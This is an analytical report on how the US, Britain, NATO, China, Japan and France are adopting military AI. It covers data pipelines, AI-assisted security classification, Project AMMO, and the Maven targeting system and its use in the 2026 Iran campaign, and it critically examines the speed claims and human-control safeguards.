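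The book is worded less carefully on its most sensitive point, who makes the decisions. It requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist and the machine decides. The ministry almost certainly meant the reverse, since one of the book's scenarios has human operators validating AI outputs, but the wording could reasonably leave a supplier unsure which to build.

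Official descriptions of the policy vary too. POST calls it "meaningful human control", while the ministry has spoken of "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The second phrase leaves more room, because a commander under heavy attack could argue that the context allowed very little involvement. Britain does not use weapons that act with no human involvement, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, and that other NATO members were having similar debates.

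The sharpest dispute is over a principle that the web's team adopted: "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast, Sylvia and Savill reject it in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. In a passage that UK Defence Journal quotes, they argue that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps and can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object.

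They are right if the comparison is between a check and no check, but the principle makes better sense as a comparison with today's process. Lawyers who have agreed on a list of protected sites before a war, and commanders who already know which strikes they may approve, will finish a review sooner than people who start from nothing. However, a team that applies "must accelerate" as a test to each safeguard will drop the slow ones, which may well include checking whether a building is still a school.

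### Dependence on American suppliers

The June letter included actions to work with the US government on British access to the most advanced American models and to avoid being locked in to a single supplier. These aims are in tension. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes worry in Westminster that Washington could use a "kill switch" to cut off systems on which British forces had come to rely. It adds that Britain can test models from American laboratories only with the laboratories' goodwill. Burnham nevertheless announced a further AI and autonomy partnership with the United States in September.

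The government is also paying for domestic alternatives. On 2 December 2026 it named the first two winners under a £180 million scheme. One is Arondite, a British company that will help the ministry run AI across its systems, including at the front. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes the scheme as a way to make the state an early customer for British start-ups. Arondite's software connects and runs AI tools, so the ministry will still need advanced models from other suppliers.

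### NATO's shared principles and American software

NATO cannot issue orders as Hegseth can. Its strategies need every member's agreement, and most of the forces and data belong to the members, so it tends to favour principles. The first NATO AI strategy, in 2021, set out six, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (the ability to switch a system off or step in) and reducing bias. The allies kept these when they revised the strategy in July 2024, and added generative AI and a plan for a shared network of testing facilities. In 2025 they published a data strategy aimed at a common system for sharing data across the alliance. In the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of the same year, they aimed to adopt new technology within 24 months at most, which is very slow for a frontier AI model compared with Hegseth's 30 days.

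NATO moved faster when it bought an existing product. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency and Palantir completed the purchase of a NATO version of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command platform, for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from stating the requirement, among the quickest in its history. That speed was possible largely because the Americans had already spent years developing the product, and the purchase made NATO more dependent on one American supplier.

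A common system at the top does not give the members a common view of targets. Tollast and colleagues warn that one ally's software may mark a site as a risk to civilians while another ally's unconnected software lists the same site as a legitimate target. Two allies might also both strike the same target with scarce and expensive weapons. Britain wants its web to pass targeting data straight to an ally's weapon using NATO standards, which would help prevent these double strikes, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as a legitimate target.

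### China's ambitions and its shopping lists

Chinese official texts treat AI as a new stage of war. The 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as moving towards "informationized" forms, in which networks and information decide the outcome, and says "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon. Since 2020 the Communist Party has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to develop mechanisation, informatisation and "intelligentization" together. The broad timeline includes a goal for the PLA's centenary in 2027, modernisation by 2035 and a world-class force by mid-century. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power described "multi-domain precision warfare", in which the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system of forces and strike them. This is an American interpretation, but it fits the Chinese texts reasonably well.

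Procurement documents suggest that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to shorten much the same data-to-decision loops as the US military. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of public requests in which PLA units and institutes asked suppliers for AI-related equipment. The requests covered software to support commanders' decisions, uncrewed vehicles, ship tracking, and tools for finding targets and producing deepfakes.

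A request shows that an office wanted something and was willing to ask for it in public, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether any unit trains with it. Classified purchases are missing, and these probably include the most important targeting systems. Counting requests can overstate or understate activity, since ten small research orders look like more activity than one secret contract for a whole command network. Open sources also cannot show how long the PLA takes to update a model with new data, which an outsider would most need to know to compare its adaptation loop with the Navy's.

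China told other governments in a 2021 position paper that weapons should remain under human control. The PLA does not appear to have published a testing rule comparable to JSP 936, so outsiders cannot tell what that commitment requires of a Chinese programme manager.

### Japan and France

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, with seven priority uses that include detecting targets, command and control, and uncrewed systems. In June 2025 it added guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort projects by risk, and high-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. A lethal weapon that works without human involvement would fail the legal and policy review. Reviews during development catch problems earlier than a final inspection would. However, the guidelines apply to research and development,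 so they do less to control a model that changes after it enters service.

France has concentrated on owning its AI systems. It created a ministerial agency for defence AI in 2024, and War on the Rocks cites it as a country pursuing its own AI and cloud systems, even though this means giving up some of the scale and performance that American companies offer.

### Where the differences are real

The three largest cases compare as follows.

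| | Britain | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Two bodies for the targeting web; the chief of the defence staff for the AI taskforce | All members, by agreement | The Communist Party, through the Central Military Commission |
| Dates | 2026, 2027 and 2030–35 for the web; almost none in the AI letter | 24 months at most to adopt new technology | 2027, 2035 and mid-century, for the whole force |
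| Speed promised | A corps plan in one hour instead of 72, by the Army chief's account | Faster adoption; no figure for decisions | No public figure |
| Human control and testing | Published policy and rulebook; officials have discussed loosening the rule on choosing targets | Six principles and a plan for shared testing | A general diplomatic commitment; no known public testing rule |

Governments all talk about speed in similar terms, but the first difference is how far they turn that talk into orders. None of these cases matches the US Navy's list of tasks by fiscal quarter. Britain comes closest, because an MP can ask whether its targeting web arrived in 2027, though the answer depends on what the ministry counts as one.

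These countries also differ in how much they depend on American suppliers, which affects the adaptation loop more than the engagement loop. A foreign headquarters using Maven may well choose targets as quickly as an American one. But if an enemy finds a way to fool the software, the headquarters may have to wait for an American company to change it, and that company may serve American customers first. China avoids this wait by building its own systems, and France hopes to do the same.

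Differences in published safeguards are the hardest to judge. The publication of JSP 936 and Japan's guidelines does not prove that anyone follows them, and China may well have strict internal rules that it keeps secret. But publication lets a British MP or a Japanese reporter compare a particular weapon with the stated rules. It also makes a retreat visible, because if British ministers let machines choose targets, they will have to change their published position or openly contradict it.

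## Moving data from the sensor to a fielded change

Of these governments, the United States has published the fullest description of an adaptation loop, the Navy's Bits2Effects Cycle. Its five stages are collection, transport, classification and access, development and analysis, and testing and employment. MeriTalk points out that an officer can use the sequence to find where work is getting stuck. For example, the destroyer's radar recording of a drone flying an unfamiliar path can get lost or delayed at any stage before it becomes a radar update.

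### Collection

In the first stage, sensors, weapons and vehicles would save their raw data automatically. Combat aircraft now have little storage, so crews often record one flight's data over the previous flight's before anyone has downloaded it. "We were treating it like trash," Wagner told a Virginia audience in August 2025, according to Breaking Defense. He added that much of what ships and drones record stays aboard, where no person or program looks at it.

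Bigger drives and a rule that crews download data after every flight would solve part of this problem, but someone would then have to handle the volume. The alternative is to choose what to keep on board the aircraft. Inside Defense reported that Chris Cleary, the Navy's principal cyber adviser, asked how much of the data has to be readily available and whether the rest can "just be lost after the fact". Companies face the same question and don't yet have a good way to predict what a pilot will want to review after a flight.

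A filter keeps what its designer already thinks is interesting, so it might discard data on a drone flying an unfamiliar path as clutter. A reasonable compromise would be to keep everything for a week or two and let the crew mark events to save for longer.

When this stage fails, engineers ask for the recording of an incident and find that it no longer exists. An auditor can check for this by requesting the raw data from ten recent flights chosen at random.

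### Transport

A deployed warship has limited satellite capacity, which an enemy may jam. Wagner said it is often faster to fly a hard drive back to the United States than to transmit its contents. For example, if the destroyer has 10 terabytes of radar data and can spare 10 megabits per second to send it, the transfer would take about 93 days. A courier who delivers the drive in three days would move the data at an effective rate of roughly 300 megabits per second.

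In Defense One's *The Navy is drowning in data* (2023), Cleary called moving data at sea a chief concern, and the Navy is still looking for better links. In a research topic listed on G2Xchange, a site that tracks federal contracts, it asked companies for a radio, microwave or laser link that a warship's crew could set up in under ten minutes. The link has to accept data from removable drives and discs, so the Navy apparently hopes to keep using the drives but transmit their data instead of flying them.

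The ship can also send less. A clip of the drone's track might be a few megabytes, enough for an engineer to start work while the full recording travels by air. Or the Navy can move the computing to the data, as it plans to do with shipboard AI models. The Decoder reports that sailors and Marines would build their own applications on top of those models. Babick writes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that whether the AI still works "when the satellite link drops" matters more to a destroyer's second-in-command than how transformative it is. Onboard AI lets a crew use its own data at once, but whatever the destroyer learns about the drone still has to leave the ship before the rest of the fleet can use it.

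Laboratory staff can easily spot a transport failure. If their newest data comes from a deployment that ended months ago, the drives with more recent data are sitting in a safe somewhere.

### Classification and access

Someone must now mark the recording with a level of secrecy, and a system must then give access to people with the right clearance and a reason to see it. Staff work from security classification guides, which list the facts about a programme that need protection. Wagner said there are too many such rules, that they are often unclear and that some contradict each other, so people mark everything as classified to be safe. In AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* (2025), Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, said the same document could be either unclassified or top secret under some guides.

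The incentives also favour over-classification. An officer who marks a file too low may lose their career, while marking it too high causes problems for an engineer the officer will never meet. The destroyer's recording shows how the drone flew, which many people need to know. It also shows how far away the radar could detect the drone, which the Navy wants to hide, so the easy choice is to make the whole file secret.

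The most obvious remedy is to have a language model read each document and propose a marking. David Broyles of CNA told a Navy conference in 2024 that this was "still really hard", according to Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*. He explained that classification guides usually state what needs protection but not why, so neither a person nor a model can work out from them how to treat a new case.

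Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the idea in 2025 on declassified government documents. The best model found just over 70% of the top secret ones, according to Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. Its macro F1 score was 0.75. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P (precision) is the share of documents given a label that deserve it, and R (recall) is the share of documents deserving a label that get it. The macro version averages F1 over all the levels of secrecy, so the rare top secret level counts as much as the common ones.

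No security officer would let such a model release documents unsupervised. But the training set was small, the human labels were uncertain, and the model, DeBERTa, is very small by current standards, so a newer one would probably do much better. A better model would still not solve Wagner's problem, because there is no right answer when two guides contradict each other.

A knowledge graph instead stores rules as linked entries, for instance that a particular radar's detection range is secret and a drone's heading is not. The software follows the links, so it gives the same answer every time and an auditor can trace why. This suits sensor data, where secrecy depends more on particular fields, such as range, frequency and position, than on the meaning of a paragraph. But somebody first has to enter every rule and settle every contradiction. Some projects combine the two methods. The Air Force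 hired a company to do so in 2023 (The Defense Post, *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract*, 2023), and the Pentagon's records chief told an audience that a department study on declassification had linked written rules to language models (ExecutiveGov, *J.D. Smith*, 2024).

Officials can also rewrite the classification rules, which is the most thorough remedy and probably the slowest. In January 2024 the Pentagon approved a policy that "completely rewrites" the old approach to secrecy in space programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By December, the magazine had reported that classification still stymied the Space Force. This is only one case, but it suggests a new policy can take a long time to reach the people who mark files.

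Wagner wanted to use all three remedies in order: make the rules clear and consistent, encode them in a graph if that helps, and only then train language models on them. This order is sensible for deciding how to mark a file. But language models can help earlier by finding contradictions between guides, because a person will check each one and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

### Battering Ram and the October 2026 pilot

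Wagner had started on this plan in his previous job with the Air Force, through a programme called Battering Ram. Beauchamp said in 2025 that the programme digitised paper guides and analysed their structure. He wanted a database listing the conditions under which each fact is unclassified, secret or top secret. The software was still being built then. On 28 August 2026 the Air Force gave companies one week to submit ideas on what it now called "ACME/Battering Ram", according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. ACME stands for Automated Classification Management Environment.

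Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made AI classification a Pentagon-wide pilot on 5 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Secretary of the Air Force must deploy a limited version within 180 days (by 3 April 2027), and the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the work. In its August notice, the Air Force had cited high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages as reasons for change.

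If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that a kind of information needs protection, and only designated officials may make one. Everyone else makes derivative decisions, which apply those rulings to new files such as the radar recording. Feinberg's phrase could mean a database that records the officials' decisions or software that decides for them. The database would be a modest and useful reform, but the software would move a legal responsibility from people to a program, so legislators should ask before April which one he meant.

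The Navy promised its own automated classification by 31 March 2027, three days before the pilot's deadline, so it must either adopt a version of ACME that nobody has tried at scale or build a tool that it may soon have to replace.

Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, asked Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about the risks. Wallin thought most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. But he worried that software could make mistakes faster than people and share secrets with allies whose security is weak. He also warned about aggregation, where an adversary pieces together a secret from harmless fragments. For example, a few hundred radar tracks from different distances would reveal how far the radar can see, even though a single track reveals little.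 A rule that checks one file at a time cannot catch this, so the Navy would need a second check on everything it has already released.

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* described an early design that kept people involved. A tool suggests a classification level, specialists settle any disagreement between the tool and the official, and the tool learns from the outcome. This safeguard works only if officials sometimes disagree with the tool. If nobody overrides a suggestion across thousands of files, the reviewers have probably stopped reading them. Before automation, the equivalent sign of failure is that nearly every file has the same high marking.

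### Catalogues, decrees and the seven-day rule

Engineers can use a correctly marked recording only if they know it exists. A data catalogue is a searchable list that gives each dataset's contents, owner and means of access. The Pentagon chose a "federated" catalogue, in which each organisation keeps its own data and its own list, and users can search all the lists.

Catalogues are one of the five "data decrees" that the Pentagon's Deputy Secretary issued in May 2021, in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). The decrees tell every component to:

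- treat data as belonging to the whole department and share it as widely as possible;
- publish datasets in the federated catalogue;
- provide automated interfaces that outside systems can read, built on open standards;
- store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software;
- follow industry's best practice on security.

The same memorandum gave the chief data officer access to all the department's data. But the officer could only "facilitate" a settlement in disputes between offices, and a data owner who refused to share faced no deadline.

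In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to enforce the decrees and gave components until 8 February to hand over their current catalogues, nearly five years after the original order. The Navy's strategy, published that summer, still set December as the date for a roadmap to improve its catalogues.

He also ordered that anyone who denies a CDAO data request must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary. Under the Department of War memorandum, the rule applies only to requests from the CDAO, so an Air Force office that turns down a Navy engineer faces no deadline unless the CDAO takes up her request. It also doesn't cover data owners who never reply. Some refusals are appropriate, such as those that protect data about people in the United States. An auditor should therefore ask how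 long requests take from submission to delivery, as well as how many refusals the under secretary received.

To speed up access, Cao wants the Navy's new AI War Council to approve in advance the changes to sharing and classification that the fleet would need in wartime, DefenseScoop reported. The council could decide now, for example, that allied navies will get drone tracks from the first day of a war. Such decisions would save days in wartime, but the council cannot foresee the circumstances, so each approval should have an expiry date.

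The Army launched a data operations centre in April 2026, which officials call a "9-1-1 for data". Units with a problem contact its brokers, who find the right source and set up a secure connection. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said in the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026) that commanders have enough data but have trouble managing it. That may be true of a division headquarters on land, but a ship whose recordings stay aboard lacks the means to send them.

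The Air Force is pursuing multi-level security, in which one system holds data at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only what their clearance allows. AI makes this harder because many assistants search a document store for relevant passages before they answer. GovCon Wire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force's Push* (2026) summarises an article in which a contractor's innovation chief warned that if the search ignores clearances, the assistant can show analysts secrets they are not cleared to see. He recommended strict filters in the search itself, which is safer than instructing the model not to reveal passages it has already retrieved.

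### Development

Once they have the recording, engineers can label the drone, retrain the radar's recognition model and test changes. New analysis software usually needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it runs on a military network, and Wagner said getting one can take months. His solution was a sandbox, an isolated network where engineers can use unvetted tools immediately. The isolation should stop bugs and malware from spreading and keep classified data from leaking.

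A sandbox lets the work start sooner but does not speed up approval, since the finished radar software still needs clearance before it runs on a ship. Having the approving officials review the software from the start of development would help more. A sandbox also needs data. Bill Streilein, then the CDAO's chief technology officer, suggested in 2024 that simulated data could stand in for classified data while a team builds its tools. But a simulated drone flies only as its programmer expects, so it cannot prepare a radar for unexpected flight paths.

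Hegseth told the CDAO to speed up ATO reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive rules not required by law. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that nine months later, on 27 October, his under secretary Emil Michael asked an advisory board to study whether common or reciprocal approvals were feasible for commercial services on classified networks. Reciprocity is therefore still unsolved on the networks that matter most in a war.

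The sign of trouble here is a growing pile of successful prototypes and no change in what the fleet uses.

### Employment

In the last stage, engineers test the change, deliver it and collect data on how it performs. Testing is hard because a model that changes every month needs testing every month.

Delivering an update takes far less bandwidth than collecting the data. At the same 10 megabits per second, a 500-megabyte update reaches the destroyer in under seven minutes, and a new tactic may be a page of text. Delivery is harder to ships that stay silent to avoid detection and to units whose links the enemy has cut. The Navy can load several versions before a ship sails and send a short signal to switch between them, or fly the update out on a drive. It can also let crews adapt the software themselves, which is fastest, but one ship's software may then classify a track as a drone when another's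 does not.

Whichever method it uses, the Navy needs a record of which version each ship runs, and crews need to be able to restore the last version that worked. If the radar misses the next drone and nobody knows whether the update was installed, engineers cannot tell whether their fix failed or never arrived. GovCIO Media & Research lists operational feedback into the first stage as part of the design, and this is the part a busy organisation is most likely to skip. To keep learning, headquarters needs to ask for the recordings made after each update.

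### Project AMMO

The Navy's most detailed public example of a faster loop is Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which has run since 2022. Uncrewed underwater vehicles search for mines, and a recognition model picks out suspicious shapes in their sonar data. A model trained over flat sand may do badly over rock, so it needs regular retraining. The Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so it could not install an improved model until a vehicle came back to the surface.

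The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose the software company Domino from 30 proposals. According to Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the project separated the software schedule from the maintenance schedule. Three contractor teams worked in one controlled environment without seeing data they weren't authorized to see. Domino says the time to retrain a model fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to deploy it to the vehicles fell from 6 months to 6 days.

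Domino sells the platform, and neither the Defense Innovation Unit nor the Navy appears to have published its own figures. Domino's figures are also ambiguous. If retraining and deployment happen one after the other, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days, but Domino also writes of a "6 day cycle". Neither figure seems to include the time needed to collect sonar data and bring it ashore, so they cover only part of what the Navy's Mean Time to Effect should count. Domino also doesn't report how many mines the retrained models find, and weekly updates would make the model worse if they caused it to miss more mines.

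There are still good reasons to believe that a large improvement took place. Most of the old delay was probably waiting, not work, and the project removed the cause of the wait. The Navy also gave Domino $16.5 million in 2025 and signed a second contract the next year, with a ceiling of $99.7 million, to use the technology for more than mine-hunting. It would be unlikely to do that if it had seen no benefit, though it may not spend the full $99.7 million.

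Mine-hunting is also an easier case than most. The vehicle brings its recordings back with it, which makes the data easier to move. Domino ran its environment at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for sensitive but unclassified data, so the teams may have avoided the worst classification delays. And mines on the seabed do not adapt quickly to a new model.

### The 24-hour cycle in Ukraine

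No public measurement seems to support Wagner's figure of under 24 hours for the countermeasure cycle in Ukraine, and the analysts who estimate a few weeks do not offer one either. A good measurement would record when one side first used a new radio frequency or drone, when the other side's counter first worked, and how many units had that counter. The number of units matters because one team may find a counter overnight while the rest of the front waits weeks for it.

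The Navy could match a 24-hour cycle only for small changes that a crew can make on board or that an engineer can work out from a short clip. If a courier takes three days to deliver the destroyer's full recording, the deadline will have passed before anyone ashore opens the file.

Wagner used the 24-hour figure mainly to argue that nobody can wait for an ATO before starting to learn. The argument holds even if the enemy takes three weeks to respond, because an approval that takes months is still too slow.

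## Moving from a detection to a strike decision

The destroyer's crew has only minutes to decide what to do about the drone, so it cannot wait for a radar update. Headquarters that plan strikes have the same problem on a larger scale. The main American software for it is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and public demonstrations, so it is a better guide to what the system can do than to how tired staff use it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) covers the human side at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters for the Middle East. The work divides roughly as follows.

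| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the feeds | Puts imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Decide which sources to connect and who may see them |
| Mark possible objects | Draws a box around anything that looks like a target | Confirm, correct or reject the label |
| Propose options | Ranks the units that could strike, by time, distance and fuel | Match weapons to targets and ask for alternatives |
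| Check | Shows no-strike zones and passes the request up the chain of command | Verify what the target is; a lawyer advises on the consequences |
| Decide | Passes the order on | A commander approves, delays or refuses |
| Assess | Gathers damage reports and can propose a new list | Judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it |

Much of the time saved probably comes from combining the feeds. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time getting data and 3% analysing it. Those percentages are a rough recollection, but if they are close, software that did all the gathering would make the work about 33 times faster without anyone thinking more quickly. A headquarters can therefore work much faster and still judge carefully, as long as it doesn't use all the saved time on more targets.

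People may do less to confirm what the software finds. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said in March that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. He was describing one kind of report, not an order to strike, but a commander who receives such a report needs to know that no analyst has looked at it.

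Many targets are on file long before a sensor detects anything. Defense One describes an intelligence staff that builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not hit. Planners turn the database into a war plan and then into orders for aircraft. An outdated entry can go uncorrected through all of these steps, as apparently happened with the school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the Iran war.

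Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven contributes. Defense One describes Anthropic's Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and doesn't recommend targets, since the parts that fuse data and assess damage predate such models. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. Both could be right if older software finds the objects and the language model sorts them on request. Even then, ranking is a large part of the choice when a headquarters has more targets than weapons. The Pentagon has told its suppliers to remove Claude after a contract dispute, so another model may already do the sorting.

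### From drone video to 100,000 users

Deputy Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts were spending 16-hour days watching it. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then turned Maven from an intelligence tool into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

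*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps worked with companies to develop the software. Companies changed it in 90-day rounds, soldiers tried it in exercises, and engineers sat beside them to see what went wrong. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. The best-known tool of the engagement loop is therefore the product of a fairly quick adaptation loop.

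Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the recent growth to the war. But on these rounded figures, the number of users grew at least as fast in percentage terms in the eight months before January as in the eight months after, so the war may have sustained the growth more than caused it.

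Maven users do not necessarily choose targets. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its units on 1 October, also uses it to file routine situation reports, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August.

In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by 30 September. Such a programme has its own line in the department's multi-year budget, which gives Palantir steadier income and Congress a specific figure to scrutinise. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the NGA to the CDAO. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that Maven had become a program of record.

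Poland has followed NATO in buying Maven, with a five-year deal worth about $300 million for all its armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Poland's defence minister said the Polish military alone would hold the keys, servers and data, though Palantir will still supply changes to the software.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps did it with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

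Probasco doesn't name anyone who measured this. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She was studying how the Army built the system, and left out details of its use because the system was operational. She doesn't give times, error rates or the number of targets for either group, or define "performance". The comparison probably came from people on the project, who knew the system best but also had the most reason to be proud of it.

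Conditions were also very different because the 2003 staff were fighting a war. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an Air Force news article about what seems to be the same cell, describes how the cell's members estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and then looked for ways to reduce it. Scarlet Dragon started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so a hasty choice would have killed nobody.

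The figure of 20 also leaves out people the cell relied on. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers. Part of the labour moved from the headquarters to the people who build and maintain the software. Because they can serve many headquarters at once, the Army as a whole still saves labour, but by less than a hundredfold.

Later versions of the claim vary. Whitworth said the team could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, Breaking Defense reported. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, said on a podcast that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven system plans Iraq-scale operations with a fraction of the staff*, which cites The Economist. A tenth of 2,000 is 200, but O'Callaghan may have meant a whole planning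 staff instead of one cell, and he added that the system had improved since. Hvylya also mentions a classified study, so the Pentagon may have better evidence than it has published. Maven probably lets far fewer people handle the same flow of targets in an exercise, but outsiders can't check how many fewer.

The figure of 1,000 an hour has also changed meaning. In 2024, Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped for 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. By March 2026, Whitworth was saying Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Software can produce recommendations at almost any rate, and he did not say how many of them staff could properly check.

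### Agent Network and the command posts

Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled in June 2026, brings AI agents into more of this work. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands.

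The seconds cover only the software's part. A commander still has to read the options, ask where they came from and choose. The department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. But an agent that offers three options has already discarded others, so an investigator would need a record of the discarded options too.

Agent Network's first uses will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The term could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will drive next or guessing which buildings will matter next month. The second would need much stronger evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in August, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for demonstrating Agent Network and the other pace-setting projects.

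The U.S. Army is trying out AI closer to the front with its Next Generation Command and Control system. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes the Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, where the 4th Infantry Division trained models to recognise and nominate targets from sensor data and the commander decided whether to fire. Colonel Chris Anderson, an Army project manager, said that storage and computing are almost unlimited at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Results from a large headquarters may not carry over to a battalion. The Army planned a division-scale trial against an opposing force for July 2026, but does not appear to have published times or error rates from it.

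The Navy's plans are at an earlier stage. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza said in April that the service would put AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that run fleet operations, to anticipate an enemy's actions and recommend responses. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports this plan but does not mention any trials.

Two other experiments do have numbers. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in Air Force wargames in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 for each problem, far more than any staff could read, so their value depends on how well the systems ranked them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about an eBook from the company Scale AI, reports that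 planning teams with AI agents finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. The summary credits an unnamed "leading defense research organization", and a vendor's eBook is unlikely to report its product's failures. But measuring both time and quality against a control group is the right design, and the gain it found is far smaller than a cut from days to seconds.

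### What the numbers from Iran count

US forces began Operation Epic Fury against Iran on 28 February 2026 and stopped for a ceasefire after 38 days. The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Targets that Maven suggested | Unnamed people, to the Washington Post |
| About 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | Central Command |
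| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck, with 2,000 munitions | The Pentagon, in a sworn statement |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. But according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), the Post reported that the military struck 1,000 targets and that the system suggested "hundreds". *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* (The Decoder) also gives "hundreds". A passage from the Post quoted on the link blog skybrian-links says the system made those suggestions during planning for a possible strike. The public evidence therefore does not show that software generated 1,000 targets in a day, and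 planners had probably prepared most of the first day's list in advance.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 1,000 more over the next three days. They averaged about 320 a day over the remaining 34 days, almost the same rate as on days two to four. At Whitworth's rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could have listed every target of the campaign in 13 hours. Something other than the supply of targets must have set the pace, most likely aircraft, crews, weapons and commanders' choices.

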